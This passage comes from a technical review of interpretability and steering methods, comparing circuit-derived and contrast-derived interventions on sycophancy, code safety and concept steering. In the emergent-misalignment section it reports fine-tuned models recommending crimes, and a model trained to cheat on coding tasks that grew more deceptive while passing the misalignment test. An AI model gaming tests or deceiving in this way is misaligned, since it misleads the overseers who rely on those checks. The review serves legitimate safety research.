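The estimate assumes that the measure changes at a constant rate from $a$ to $a'$. Suppose a head's output is a single number that goes from 0 to 3, and the measure initially rises by 2 for each unit. The estimate is 6, but if the measure stops rising once the output reaches 2, the true effect is 4. An estimate can also be far too small. If the measure is flat near the starting activation, the gradient there is zero and so is the estimate, even though a full patch might move the activation well past the flat region. *AtP* (2024) finds this problem in saturated attention. It also finds that the method overlooks components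 whose positive and negative effects cancel, and it proposes a fix for each problem.

These errors seem to matter much more in some cases than in others. Marks and colleagues found the estimates accurate for most features, but too low in the earliest layers. They therefore took gradients at ten points between the two activations, which takes more compute but gives more accurate estimates. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) scored connections between components. Its estimates matched exact patching fairly weakly ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were about twice as large as the true effects. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested two models that control robots. In one, the estimates correlated with the exact effects at 0.946. In the other, they predicted a large positive effect for one type of change, while exact patching gave a negative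 one.

More recent work tries to correct the estimates with little extra computation. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) shows that most of the error comes from the curvature of the measure, which one additional calculation can estimate. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2. It is probably best to use gradients to shortlist components and then patch each of those exactly. This won't recover a component that the gradients missed, so it is worth patching a random sample of the rest as well.

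In *Circuit Fingerprints*, Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026) look for circuits without patching or gradients. They run each of two candidate answers, such as "Paris" and "Rome", through the model on its own and take the difference between the resulting activations. They then rank components by how closely each component's change between two prompts aligns with that difference. On standard tasks with short answers, this picked out circuits about as well as gradient methods did. The method is a promising shortcut, but a high score only predicts that a component matters, so the developer would still have to intervene on the component to check.

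### Testing the group together

Components interact, so a ranking of single components is not a circuit. In the example with the three invented heads, suppose that patching A and B together has an effect of 7, even though their separate effects add up to 11. This could happen if later layers need the user's opinion from only one of them. Suppose also that patching A and C together has an effect of 9, because some later component responds only when both have changed. The best pair is then A and C, even though C scored zero by itself.

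Marks and colleagues check a group $C$ by keeping it intact and replacing everything else in the model with its mean. They define the group's faithfulness as

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(M)$ is the measure for the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ is the measure with every component replaced. A score of 1 means that the group alone reproduces the behavior. They also run the reverse test, replacing the group and keeping the rest, which should bring the score close to 0. If it doesn't, other parts of the model can produce the behavior without the group.

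Marks and colleagues applied these tests to grammatical agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small model. On average, fewer than 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. But a circuit also has to be small enough for people to examine. For sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", the circuit they examined by hand had 86 parts and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

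In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) give an even clearer example of why single scores are not enough. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found six neurons in six different layers that favor words starting with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them did almost nothing, so a developer who tested neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of the six mattered much. Removing all six changed the probability of the model's top choice by 0.42 on average, and after "Diagnostic services play an", the model's preferred word went from "essential" to "crucial". They then removed all 86,016 neurons in those layers except the six and four others that rank among the most important on more than a fifth of all prompts. The top choice's probability changed by only 0.08.

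### Function vectors

The most direct way for a developer to use a group of components is to reuse its output. Todd and colleagues build function vectors this way, by summing the average outputs of heads they chose by patching. They average each head's indirect effect over all of their tasks, so they use the same ten heads in GPT-J for every task. Whether the vector produces antonyms or capital cities therefore depends on which task's prompts they use to compute the heads' average outputs.

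Averaged over six tasks, GPT-J gave the right answer 5.5% of the time when the prompt contained no demonstrations. Adding the function vector raised this to 57.5%. In the largest Llama 2 model, where the vector was built from 100 heads instead of ten, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions the model could answer when given demonstrations.

Todd and colleagues also tried adding the average of a whole layer's residual stream, which involves no causal test and reached only 9.5% in GPT-J. I would be cautious about reading this as evidence against behavior-derived vectors, because the layer average includes everything the prompts have in common. A difference in means would subtract much of that.

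Some function vectors can be combined by arithmetic. Todd and colleagues built a vector for giving the capital of the last country in a list by adding the vectors for "copy the last item" and "give the first item's capital", then subtracting the one for "copy the first item". The combined vector produced the right answer 60% of the time, compared with 15% for a vector extracted directly from the combined task. The same approach was right only 7% of the time for antonyms, so developers can't count on it. The vectors can also do more than intended. The English-to-French vector sometimes made the model translate the intended word and then continue the sentence in French.

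Later researchers have mostly studied how much the ranking depends on the prompts. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) used the same scoring on 37 tasks. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) replaced the demonstrations with written instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". The resulting vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But instructions and demonstrations shared only seven of their top 20 heads in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models, and four in the 8-billion-parameter ones. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, although in some cases adding the same vector twice worked just as well.

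Opiełka and colleagues found the same heads when they patched from open-ended prompts into multiple-choice ones, which suggests that the heads' dependence on the prompts is not just a result of patching between prompts of the same format.

All of these tasks have a short correct answer, and the score is the probability of that answer's first token. Sycophancy has no such token, so a developer who wanted a function vector for candor would have to score whole responses, as in the haiku example, and would face the same problems.

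### Switching off features

A developer can also use a circuit to find and remove something the model shouldn't rely on. Marks and colleagues tested this on a profession classifier trained only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, in which gender predicted the profession perfectly. When tested on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, the classifier identified the profession correctly 61.9% of the time and its output matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time, so it had mainly learned to detect gender.

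They used attribution to find the circuit of 67 features behind the classifier's predictions. They then looked at the texts that activated each feature and the words it promoted, and judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to the profession. Many of these promoted language associated with women. They set all 55 to zero.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Match with gender | Accuracy on worst group |
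|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features off, chosen by reading | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features off, chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons replaced by means, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

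The worst group is whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession has the lowest accuracy. Chance is 50% in the middle column, so switching off the features removed nearly all the dependence on gender. More surprisingly, retraining on the original biased data improved accuracy on professions without bringing the gender bias back.

Marks and colleagues chose the features without labeled examples of male nurses or female professors. A method based on contrast pairs would normally need such examples, or at least a developer who already suspected gender. With their method, a person could notice the problem by reading the circuit. This is the best argument I know of for the causal route, but it depends on features that people can interpret. When Marks and colleagues tried the same thing with neurons, they could interpret essentially none of them and gave up.

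The causal scores show what the classifier uses, but it used both gender and profession, so a person had to decide which uses were legitimate. This judgment may be harder for sycophancy, since a feature that represents the user's opinion is also useful for understanding the question. The experiment also involved a tiny model and a choice between two labels, which is very different from a disposition that shows up over a long conversation.

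Later work has made circuits of this kind easier to find and has weakened the case against building them from neurons. Shilov and colleagues cite 2026 research that used a better attribution method and found that, on grammatical agreement, circuits made of neurons were as sparse and faithful as circuits made of features. Their own search of ten million prompts found thousands of candidate groups, but these explained at least one layer's contribution on only 10.3% of new prompts. The examples they describe involve tasks such as grammar, arithmetic and closing parentheses, and nothing as broad as sycophancy.

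### Steering a feature found by comparing two models

OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment comes closest to a causal account of a broad disposition. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model (training it further on a smaller, specialized dataset) on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general. After OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice, a user asked it for ways to make money quickly, and its suggestions included robbing a bank.

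Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to look for what makes fine-tuned models misaligned. They ran the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that tend to elicit misaligned answers, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features by adding the feature's direction to the residual stream at a middle layer. For the most effective features, they adjusted the strength so that no more than 10% of responses were incoherent. This left ten features that could make the original model misaligned, and could make fine-tuned models less misaligned when subtracted.

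The first stage of this procedure is behavior-derived, since it only compares average activations. The second stage adds the causal test, which affects which features are chosen. Wang and colleagues ranked the features by how much their activation had increased. Of the ten steering features, the strongest ranked 10th and the others ranked between 31st and 573rd, so taking only the top-ranked feature would have missed all ten.

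OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) calls Feature 10 the "toxic persona" feature because it responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several of the other features relate to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. The toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. The paper reports that subtracting the toxic persona feature almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in one trained on bad legal advice. It also describes steering with a single vector as something of a "blunt instrument", since strong steering sometimes produced incoherent or truncated answers.

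Wang and colleagues' main test of misalignment also missed a change in behavior. When they trained another model to cheat on coding tasks, it became more deceptive but scored 0% on the test. The toxic persona feature was more active in that model, so measuring the feature revealed a change that the test did not. Researchers who relied on the test alone would have had no reason to look for a cause.

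They acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case. They already knew about the behavior, a grader could detect it reliably, and the fine-tuning was brief. Further training on about 120 examples of secure code was also a simple alternative to steering, and it reduced misalignment in the insecure-code model to roughly zero.

Two follow-ups from OpenAI extend the method. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that the features that change most may not cause the misbehavior, and that developers often don't have a "before" model to compare with. They instead take one model that sometimes misbehaves, collect good and bad responses to the same prompts, and use attribution to estimate which features made the bad responses more likely. The top 100 features found this way included more that could steer the behavior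 than the top 100 found by comparing activations.

In one of their two test cases, which is close to sycophancy, the model sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. 148 pairs of responses were enough to find features that changed this behavior. Surprisingly, the strongest was a feature for provocative, extreme rhetoric, which was also the strongest for misalignment in general. Subtracting it to reduce sycophancy would probably also change how the model writes about any heated subject.

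Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the original approach in four open models. They took the features whose activation had increased most, read descriptions of them, and chose candidates that seemed related to topics such as manipulation or jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's restrictions). About 20% of the candidates caused misalignment when added. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of responses misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful data. Randomly chosen features from the same lists almost never caused misalignment, so strong steering alone doesn't explain the effect. A feature's position in the ranking did not predict how well it steered the model.

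Vetter and colleagues also found that the features best at causing misalignment were not always good at removing it. In Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, subtracting the strongest ones did not consistently restore good behavior across models fine-tuned on medical, legal and security data. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined features whose activation had fallen after fine-tuning and found one associated with the model's normal role as an assistant. Adding it back reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model tested, with almost no incoherence. Conversely, many of the features best at restoring good behavior did little to cause bad behavior when subtracted from the original model. A developer who wants to suppress a disposition should therefore test suppression directly, in a model that has the disposition.

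## What direct comparisons of the two routes found

A comparison of the two routes is easiest to interpret when only one thing changes. If one developer adds a difference-in-means vector to a layer and another switches off three heads, their interventions differ in site, direction and probably data, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Three studies kept most of these factors the same. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used the same steering methods and varied how they chose the attention heads. Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, applied the same kind of vector to a whole layer and to two sets of heads. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, kept the layer the same and varied the direction.

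| Comparison | Site | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Generative causal mediation (Sankaranarayanan and colleagues) | Varies: heads chosen in five ways | The same three steering methods for each choice of heads |
| Safer code (Yan and Yao) | Varies: best layer, probe-ranked heads or knockout-ranked heads | Difference in means at each site |
| DuoSteer (Yan and Yao) | Two sets of knockout-ranked heads | Two differences in means |
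| AxBench (Wu and colleagues) | Fixed layer | Varies: difference in means, sparse-autoencoder feature and others |

The first two studies still derive the direction mainly from contrasting examples, so they test only whether a causal experiment is a good way to choose the site, which is one part of the circuit-derived route.

### Five ways to choose attention heads

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested their procedure, generative causal mediation, on three open models with 10 to 14 billion parameters (Qwen, OLMo and SOLAR) and on three tasks: making the model criticize a haiku that its user loves, refuse a harmless request, or answer in verse. For each task they ranked the attention heads in five ways: by activation patching, by attribution patching, by knockout, by probe accuracy (as in inference-time intervention), and at random.

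They then steered the highest-ranked heads in three ways. Difference-in-means steering adds the usual vector to each head's output. Mean steering overwrites the output with a scaled copy of its average on the contrasting prompts. Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) trains a small edit on prompts paired with the desired responses. For every combination, they tried 10 strengths and 12 shares of the heads, from 1% to 100%. A response counted as a success only if a judge model gave it the highest rating for the target behavior, for relevance and for fluency.

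These are the success rates, averaged over all models, tasks and settings:

| How they chose the heads | Difference in means | Mean steering | ReFT | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Attribution patching | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Probes | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Random | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Knockout | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

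Both kinds of patching beat probes overall, but nearly all of the advantage came from difference-in-means steering. With mean steering and ReFT, the lead over probes was at most 0.03. ReFT may gain little from patching because it is trained on the desired responses, which can make up for a poor choice of heads. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also counted how often at least one causal ranking significantly beat probes or random heads: 94% of comparisons with difference in means, 78% with mean steering and 44% with ReFT. This count favors the causal route, because a win by any of its three rankings was enough.

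Mean steering at heads chosen by patching comes closest to a fully circuit-derived intervention because, like a function vector, it reuses the average outputs of causally important heads. It did only slightly better than mean steering at probe-ranked heads, and clearly worse than difference-in-means steering at the heads chosen by patching. That last combination, which uses a causal test to choose the heads and contrasting examples to compute the direction, performed best.

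The advantage also varied by task. With difference in means, heads chosen by activation patching averaged 0.36 on verse, while those chosen by probes averaged 0.15, about the same as random heads. The choice of heads mattered least on sycophancy, the task most relevant to this comparison, where the averages were 0.76 for activation patching, 0.67 for probes and 0.59 for random heads.

An average over 120 settings measures how well an intervention works across good and bad settings, not how well it works once a developer has tuned it. Knockout had the worst average, but it produced the best setting of the three causal rankings in 6 of the 27 combinations of model, task and steering method. In one of these, steering 9% of the heads made Qwen answer in verse 96% of the time.

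Attribution patching performed as well as activation patching, so developers with limited computing power can use it instead. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) found that an even simpler score, which counts only what a head adds directly to the output, worked about as well as a full gradient. In *ChainSearch* (2026), however, ranking heads by how well they separated contrasting examples had no consistent advantage over choosing random heads on a synthetic reasoning task.

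### New prompts, and steering everything

The results so far come from the same 50 pairs of prompts per task that Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used to rank the heads and build the vectors. On new prompts, success was 40% to 80% for refusal, 20% to 80% for verse, and 10% to 30% for sycophancy. Unlike the earlier haiku prompts, the new sycophancy prompts test whether the model goes along with an expert's stated opinion. A vector that makes the model harsher about poetry may have little to do with that. The team tested the new prompts using only the best causal ranking for each model and task, so the results don't show whether probe-ranked heads would have transferred better.

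Attempts to reduce sycophancy have had equally uneven results elsewhere. *LocUS* (Tallini, Basile and colleagues, 2026) compared steering at every layer, at heads with accurate probes, and at heads whose outputs align with words related to the behavior. None of these ways of choosing sites involves a causal test. In DeepSeek 7B, difference in means at every layer lowered the sycophancy score from 57.0 to 41.5, and steering probe-ranked heads lowered it to 37.4. The paper's own method, which uses the word-aligned heads, lowered it to 14.9 but nearly doubled the model's perplexity, where lower is better. In Llama 8B, the score started at 80.9 and no method got it below 80.2, so the choice of site was probably not the main problem in that model.

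LocUS also restricts the direction, keeping only the part of each vector that aligns with the chosen words. This mattered at least as much as the choice of heads. In Mistral 7B, choosing heads by their alignment with words lowered the score from 66.5 to 59.3, about the same as with probe-ranked heads (58.5). Restricting the direction as well lowered it to 52.0.

Choosing heads may not always be necessary. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues added the plain difference in means to every head at once, without scaling it up. On some models and tasks, this worked about as well as steering only the chosen heads, including on some of the new prompts. It sometimes made responses less fluent or less relevant, but it caused very little loss on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Steering with the causal rankings that picked out the smallest sets of heads tended to cause the largest losses.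 Strength may explain this, because the best difference-in-means settings for small sets of heads used strengths of 6 to 10, which changed each of those heads much more.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues reply that their targets were simple. They expect choosing heads to matter more when a developer wants to control several concepts at once, or a concept that the model represents only weakly. Code that has to be both safe and correct is an example of the first. Their expectation is plausible, but their experiments don't test it.

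### Safer code from a layer or from heads

Yan and Yao wanted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write Python code with fewer security vulnerabilities. They collected pairs of safe and vulnerable programs that the model had written for the same prompt. In one pair, the vulnerable program executes a user's input as code, while the safe one treats it as plain text. The pairs cover five types of vulnerability:

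- path traversal, which lets a user reach files outside the intended folder
- cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker insert scripts into a web page
- code injection, which lets a user's input run as code
- improper certificate validation, which skips the check that a server is genuine
- unsafe deserialization, which loads stored data in a way that can run an attacker's code

For each type, they computed difference-in-means vectors and added them at one of three sites: the layer with the most accurate probe, the heads with the most accurate probes, or the heads whose knockout most changed the model's preference for the safe program over the vulnerable one. They divided each vector by the standard deviation of the activations at its site, so that a strength of 1 always shifted the activations by roughly one standard deviation.

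A head's probe accuracy did not predict its causal effect. The Spearman correlation between the two, which measures how well their rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, was between −0.07 and 0.02 for every type of vulnerability. The heads with the largest causal effects ranked between about 65th and 250th by probe accuracy.

This result is limited because Yan and Yao, to save computation, ran knockouts only on the 256 heads with the most accurate probes, out of 1,024. Two rankings can agree well across all the heads and still look unrelated within the top quarter. For path traversal, no head's probe reached 65% accuracy, so the order of those 256 heads may have been mostly noise. Still, a developer who steered the top 32 heads by probe accuracy would have missed the most causally important head for every type.

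They then tested the vectors on 274 new coding questions. A code analyzer looked for vulnerabilities, and GPT-4.1 judged whether each program did what the question asked. The joint score is $C(1-V)$, where $C$ is the share of correct programs and $V$ is the share of vulnerable programs. The table gives percentages averaged over the five types, weighted equally.

| Method | Vulnerable | Correct | Joint score |
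|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 41.9 | 57.7 | 32.3 |
| Vector at the best layer | 28.9 | 59.5 | 43.6 |
| Vectors at probe-ranked heads | 33.1 | 63.7 | 42.2 |
| Vectors at knockout-ranked heads | 21.1 | 51.6 | 42.2 |
| DuoSteer | 15.8 | 65.2 | 57.9 |
| Security hints in the prompt | 16.8 | 40.1 | 33.4 |
| Fine-tuning on safe, correct code | 37.3 | 44.7 | 27.4 |

Among the methods that add one safety direction, knockout-ranked heads reduced vulnerabilities the most, halving the rate. But they made the code less likely to work correctly for four of the five vulnerability types. For code injection, the share of correct programs fell from 25.5% to 9.8%. Probe-ranked heads did little harm to correctness. They cut the vulnerability rate for unsafe deserialization from 64.7% to 23.5%, but changed the other four rates by less than six points in either direction.

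The three sites are effectively tied on the joint score. Four of the five vulnerability types had only 51 questions each, so one program changes a rate by about two percentage points. Knockout-ranked heads scored highest for cross-site scripting and certificate validation, and probe-ranked heads scored highest for the other three types. The layer has the highest average but did not come first for any type. Developers who care mostly about security have some reason to prefer the knockout-ranked heads, but these heads offer no advantage over the simplest method if the code also needs to work.

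Multiplying the two rates is also a rough way to combine them. Before steering, 45.1% of the programs in the cross-site scripting test were safe and 90.2% were correct, for a joint score of 40.7. The share of programs that were both safe and correct could have been between 35.3% and 45.1%, depending on how much the two groups overlapped.

### Adding a second direction

DuoSteer is Yan and Yao's answer to the loss of correctness. It adds a safety direction at one set of heads and a correctness direction at another. To build the correctness direction, they paired safe programs that worked with safe programs that didn't. Both halves of each pair are safe, so safety mostly cancels in the difference. They then used knockouts to find the heads that matter for correctness. The edit to a head's output $z$ is

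$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha_s \frac{v_s}{\sigma}\,[\text{head} \in H_s] + \alpha_c \frac{v_c}{\sigma}\,[\text{head} \in H_c]$$

where $v_s$ and $v_c$ are the head's safety and correctness vectors, $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ are their strengths, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's output. $H_s$ and $H_c$ are the two sets of heads. Each bracket equals 1 if the head belongs to that set and 0 if it doesn't, so a head in both sets receives both vectors.

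DuoSteer raised the average joint score to 57.9. For unsafe deserialization, the analyzer found no vulnerabilities, and 94.1% of the programs were correct, compared with 58.8% before. That type accounts for much of DuoSteer's lead. Averaged over the other four types, its joint score is 48.8, compared with 43.8 for a single vector at the best layer. For path traversal, DuoSteer scored 43.0, worse than no intervention (48.9).

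DuoSteer differs from the layer method in using a second direction and a different site, so its results don't prove that harder targets need causally chosen heads. Yan and Yao did show that one combined direction is not enough. When they built a single vector from safe, correct programs and vulnerable, incorrect ones, and added it at the causal heads, the joint score averaged 32.1, about the same as with no intervention. They did not try both directions at the best layer or at probe-ranked heads, so the second direction could account for most of the improvement.

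They attribute part of DuoSteer's success to the safety and correctness heads being largely separate, which lets a developer adjust each behavior on its own. The results by type don't fit this very well:

| Type of vulnerability | Heads shared by the two sets | Gain in joint score over knockout-ranked heads with one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate validation | 2 of 32 | 0.0 |
| Path traversal | 4 of 32 | 3.4 |
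| Code injection | 16 of 64 | 10.7 |
| Cross-site scripting | 10 of 32 | 14.5 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 25 of 64 | 50.0 |

DuoSteer helped most where the sets overlapped most. With only five types, this could easily be a coincidence, but it doesn't support the idea that the method works because the heads are separate.

Yan and Yao chose the number of heads and the steering strengths on the same questions they used for the final results. They describe these results as the method's capacity, and the scores are probably somewhat too high for every kind of steering. The problem may be worst for DuoSteer, which has two strengths and two sets of heads to tune. When they chose its settings again using separate data, its average joint score fell only slightly, to 55.0, and it still scored better than the model without intervention for four of the five types. They did not repeat this check for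 the methods with a single direction.

DuoSteer also improved the joint score for all five types on a second model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The average gain was about 12 points, compared with about 26 for Llama. This test did not include the layer or the probe-ranked heads, so the comparison between sites comes from only one model.

### Why knockouts failed in one study and worked in the other

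Knockout-ranked heads had the lowest average success in Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' study, but in Yan and Yao's they reduced vulnerabilities more than any other single-direction method. Neither paper explains the difference, so any explanation has to be inferred from the published numbers.

The steering method probably explains much of the disagreement. Yan and Yao steered heads mainly with difference in means. With that method, knockouts also beat probes in the other study, by 0.41 to 0.37 on average and in six of the nine combinations of model and task. The low overall figure for knockouts comes from mean steering and ReFT. Mean steering may do badly because it overwrites a head's output. A head that the model uses for many purposes can rank high under knockout, and overwriting its output removes everything it contributed, whereas difference in means adds a vector and leaves the original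 output in place. It is less clear why ReFT also did badly at these heads.

The studies also measured success differently. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues rejected any response that was not fully fluent and relevant, so damage to the model's writing counted as failure. The vulnerability rate does not measure damage, because a program that doesn't work can still be free of vulnerabilities. When correctness is also counted, knockouts lose their advantage over probes, and both average 42.2. The two studies therefore conflict less than they appear to. In both, knockouts may find heads that strongly affect both the target behavior and things the developer wants to keep.

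Probes may also have improved the knockout ranking in the code study. Yan and Yao only considered heads with relatively accurate probes, which may have excluded some heads that matter for writing any text at all. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues did not filter heads this way. If this filter explains the result, the successful method in the code study was a combination of a probe and a causal test. A fairly easy way to check would be to rank all 1,024 heads by knockout and repeat the steering. Yan and Yao also suggest replacing activations with values from contrasting examples instead of zeros, which would make their ranking method more like the one that did best in the other study.

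### Features against averages on AxBench

AxBench, an older benchmark from January 2025, compares directions at a fixed layer. Wu and colleagues used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. Each concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, came from the written label of a sparse-autoencoder feature. The task was to make the model include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. This is very different from reducing sycophancy, because it adds a topic to a response instead of changing how the model treats its user.

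A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{b}+\frac{1}{c}}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any one rating makes the score zero. So a method that forces the concept into every sentence scores badly if its answers no longer make sense.

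Prompting averaged 0.894. ReFT-r1, a vector the researchers trained to both detect and steer the concept, averaged 0.543. Difference in means, built from 144 examples per concept, averaged 0.239, and the matching features averaged 0.165. Difference in means beat the matching feature in only 58.7% of comparisons.

These features were not circuit-derived, because nobody had tested whether they affected the output. Wu and colleagues chose each one by its label, which mostly describes the text that activates the feature. They acknowledge that poor labels probably explain some of the weak results. They also tried choosing the feature that best detected each concept in the training examples, but those features steered slightly worse (0.157).

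Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, added a causal test. They strengthen a feature while the model continues a neutral phrase, "In my experience," and check whether the words associated with the feature become more likely. They then drop the features that fail. In Gemma-2-9B, the scores were:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Features (Wu and colleagues) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
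| Features, no filter (Arad and colleagues) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Features, strictest filter (Arad and colleagues) | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference in means (Wu and colleagues) | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Prompting (Wu and colleagues) | 1.075 | 1.072 |

With the filter, features score well above difference in means, but this doesn't clearly favor causal selection, because the feature scores had already risen before Arad and colleagues applied any filter. At layer 31, about three quarters of the improvement over the original result came from rerunning the experiment, perhaps because the instructions differed or the judge was unstable. Arad and colleagues did not rerun difference in means, so its score might have risen too.

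The filter also removes concepts from the average. Each concept had one feature, so dropping a feature drops its concept too, while the figure for difference in means covers all 500 concepts. A developer who needs to steer a particular concept can't substitute another one that steers well.

Later results on causal filters are mixed. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) chose features by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token, which improved AxBench scores in all three models it tested. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead gave features better labels by matching when they activate to the tags that users put on forum posts. For several forums, the resulting features steered about as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, but less well than prompting. Removing the causal filter from their procedure made little difference.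 They kept only the 50 best matches between features and labels, so their results, too, describe favorable cases.

In *From Input to Output* (2026), a language model chose features using evidence about both what activates them and how they affect the output. The test measured steering scores as the filter kept more or fewer of 500 concepts. This method did 30.5% better than Arad and colleagues' filter and 23.2% better than no filter, which implies that their filter did about 6% worse than none. The experiment used only one layer of a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, but it suggests that a quick causal test on one neutral phrase is an unreliable way to choose features, even if it sometimes helps a great deal.

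## Whether finding the cause shows where to intervene

Researchers who derive interventions from circuits assume that the component that causes a behavior is also the best place to change it. They often use an experiment to choose a site, then treat a successful edit there as evidence that they found the right component. But all layers add to the same residual stream, so a developer may be able to override a computation by editing a component that played no role in it.

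### Editing facts in GPT-J

The first serious challenge came from research on editing the facts a model has learned. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied methods that alter a model's weights, so their results apply only indirectly to interventions on activations. The main method they studied, ROME, rewrites one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer, such as placing the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default, a choice based on causal tracing.

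Causal tracing is a form of activation patching. Researchers add random noise to the vectors for the subject of a sentence to obscure what the subject is. They then restore the original activations at a few adjacent layers and measure the tracing effect, which is the fraction of the correct answer's lost probability that returns. In one example about the Space Needle, noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.5, the tracing effect there would be 0.54.

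Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J could produce correctly and edited each one at several layers. If tracing showed where to edit, editing a layer should work best for the facts that tracing placed in that layer. At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

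These percentages make the result look a little stronger than it is. ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the conclusion also held for other measures of success, for a second model, and for erasing or strengthening facts instead of replacing them. Tracing helped most when the edit had to produce the true answer from a noisy input, which is almost exactly the situation that tracing measures, but even then it explained only another 3% of the variation.

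Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. They don't conclude that tracing is useless, since tracing results averaged over many facts had drawn attention to the MLPs at the subject's last token, where edits work better than at other tokens.

The answer may also depend on the kind of causal test. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) separates the parts of a model that look up a fact from the parts that later extract it for the answer. It finds that causal tracing and attribution patching tend to pick out the extraction parts, and argues that this makes the resulting edits less robust. If so, a better account of the mechanism could still lead to better edits.

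### Random heads that work as well

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested whether a successful edit shows where a behavior comes from. They repeated inference-time intervention on Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and chose the 16 heads with the most accurate truthfulness probes. They tested the model on TruthfulQA, 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The score multiplies average truthfulness by average informativeness, so a model can't score well by giving only noncommittal answers.

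They first added difference-in-means vectors at either the 16 chosen heads or 16 random ones, repeating the random choice 16 times. The vectors worked much better at the chosen heads and often had no noticeable effect at the random ones. But the random heads may have failed because their vectors were bad. The probes and the vectors come from the same activations, so a head with an inaccurate probe probably also gets a noisy vector. The result therefore doesn't establish that the chosen heads control truthfulness.

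Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best edit they could find at each set of heads. They trained it on pairs of truthful and untruthful answers to the same question, so that it made the truthful answer more likely relative to the other. In each layer, the edit is

$$r \leftarrow r + (a^\top o)\sum_{h \in H} W_h b_h$$

where $r$ is the residual stream, $o$ contains the outputs of all the layer's heads, and $H$ is the set of heads they allowed the edit to use. $W_h$ is the fixed matrix that converts head $h$'s output into a change in the residual stream. Training sets $b_h$, the direction for each head, and $a$, which determines the strength from the layer's current activations. An ordinary steering vector would have a constant strength instead of $a^\top o$. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the model with the same objective and no restriction on heads, which gave nearly perfect results.

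| Heads | Difference in means | Trained edit |
|---|---|---|
| 16 with the most accurate probes | Clear improvement | About as good as fine-tuning |
| 16 at random | Often no noticeable effect | Often as good as the chosen heads |
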